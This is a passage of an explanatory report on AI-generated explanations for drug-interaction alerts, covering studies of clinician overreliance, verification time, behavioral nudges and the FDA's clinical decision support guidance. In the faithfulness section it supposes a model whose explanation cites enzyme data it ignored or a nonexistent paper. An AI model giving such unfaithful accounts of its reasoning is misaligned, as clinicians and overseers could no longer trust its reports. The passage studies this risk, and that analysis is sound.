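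An explanation also gives pharmacists a specific claim they can confirm in a reference work, such as "clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4." If they are told only that the drugs interact, they have no obvious place to start checking.

Explanations are most useful when checking them is easier than doing the whole task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. The AI suggested an answer, and the explanation highlighted its path through the maze. In hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, presumably because following a highlighted path is much easier than finding one. A pharmacist can similarly check an explanation of a well-known drug pair by looking up the enzyme. For a new drug whose enzymes nobody has studied, checking could require a laboratory experiment.

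### Do clinicians check, and how long does it take?

Most of these studies didn't record whether clinicians verified what they read. Chanda and colleagues required doctors to judge every passage before giving a final answer, so their participants probably checked more carefully than busy doctors would. The participants still abandoned most of their right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, so requiring people to look at a source doesn't ensure that they judge it correctly.

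Checking also takes time. The session was expected to last 20 to 30 minutes, or about 75 to 113 seconds per question, including the doctor's first answer. Looking up an unfamiliar mechanism in a reference work could easily take longer. At one minute per alert, checking the 726 alerts that GPT-5 raised in Ceylan and colleagues' study would take about 12 hours.

Speed comparisons don't show whether doctors check a model's output either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The doctors with access may have saved time on diagnosis and spent some of it checking the model's output, or they may have checked very little.

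Directing attention to doubtful cases may work better than asking clinicians to check everything. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), researchers randomized 72 doctors with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

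The trial combined the two cues, so it doesn't show which one helped. The approach also depends on how well the rating models detect errors. They may detect planted errors more easily than plausible false mechanisms, and a green light on a reversed explanation could make clinicians' decisions worse.

### What the FDA's guidance requires

US law treats some software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains the four criteria that software must meet to be exempt. One is that the developer intends the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails a criterion remains a device and can face FDA oversight, but it isn't illegal. The guidance is not legally binding.

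The FDA's examples of exempt software include notifications about drug interactions, as long as they also meet the criterion on independent review. The notifications in those examples cover known interactions, or use current prescribing information or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A model that predicts a new interaction from two chemical structures doesn't clearly fit these examples.

The FDA recommends that developers supply several kinds of information so that clinicians can review a recommendation. A generated explanation could provide only some of it.

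| Information the FDA recommends | Could a generated explanation provide it? |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | No, this belongs in the product's documents |
| Required input data and their quality | Partly, by naming the facts the model received |
| How the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language | No, clinicians need a description of the data and test results |
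| Relevant facts about the patient, including what is missing or unknown | Yes, if the explanation is accurate |

Clinicians also need to be able to check an explanation's sources. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies fails the criterion on independent review, partly because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports. An explanation of a drug interaction would have the same problem if it cited a paper that the clinician can't open or that doesn't exist.

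Faithfulness could be a harder problem. Another FDA example fails partly because clinicians can't learn which key variables influenced the recommendations. Suppose a model predicts an interaction because the new drug resembles clarithromycin, but its explanation cites enzyme data that the model ignored. A pharmacist could check the enzyme data and still not learn why the model made the prediction. The FDA doesn't use the term "faithfulness" in these examples, but an unfaithful explanation doesn't seem able to show clinicians which variables influenced a recommendation.

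The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical. An interaction alert during a routine prescription renewal probably allows time for review, while one in an emergency department may not.

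The criterion concerns what developers intend clinicians to be able to do, so software could meet it even if few clinicians review its reasoning. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design works. A useful test of generated explanations would include some wrong ones and measure how often clinicians notice the errors.

Covington also lists AI among the subjects on which the guidance is silent, although the FDA does name machine learning as one method that developers might need to describe. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterward. By early November it had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*
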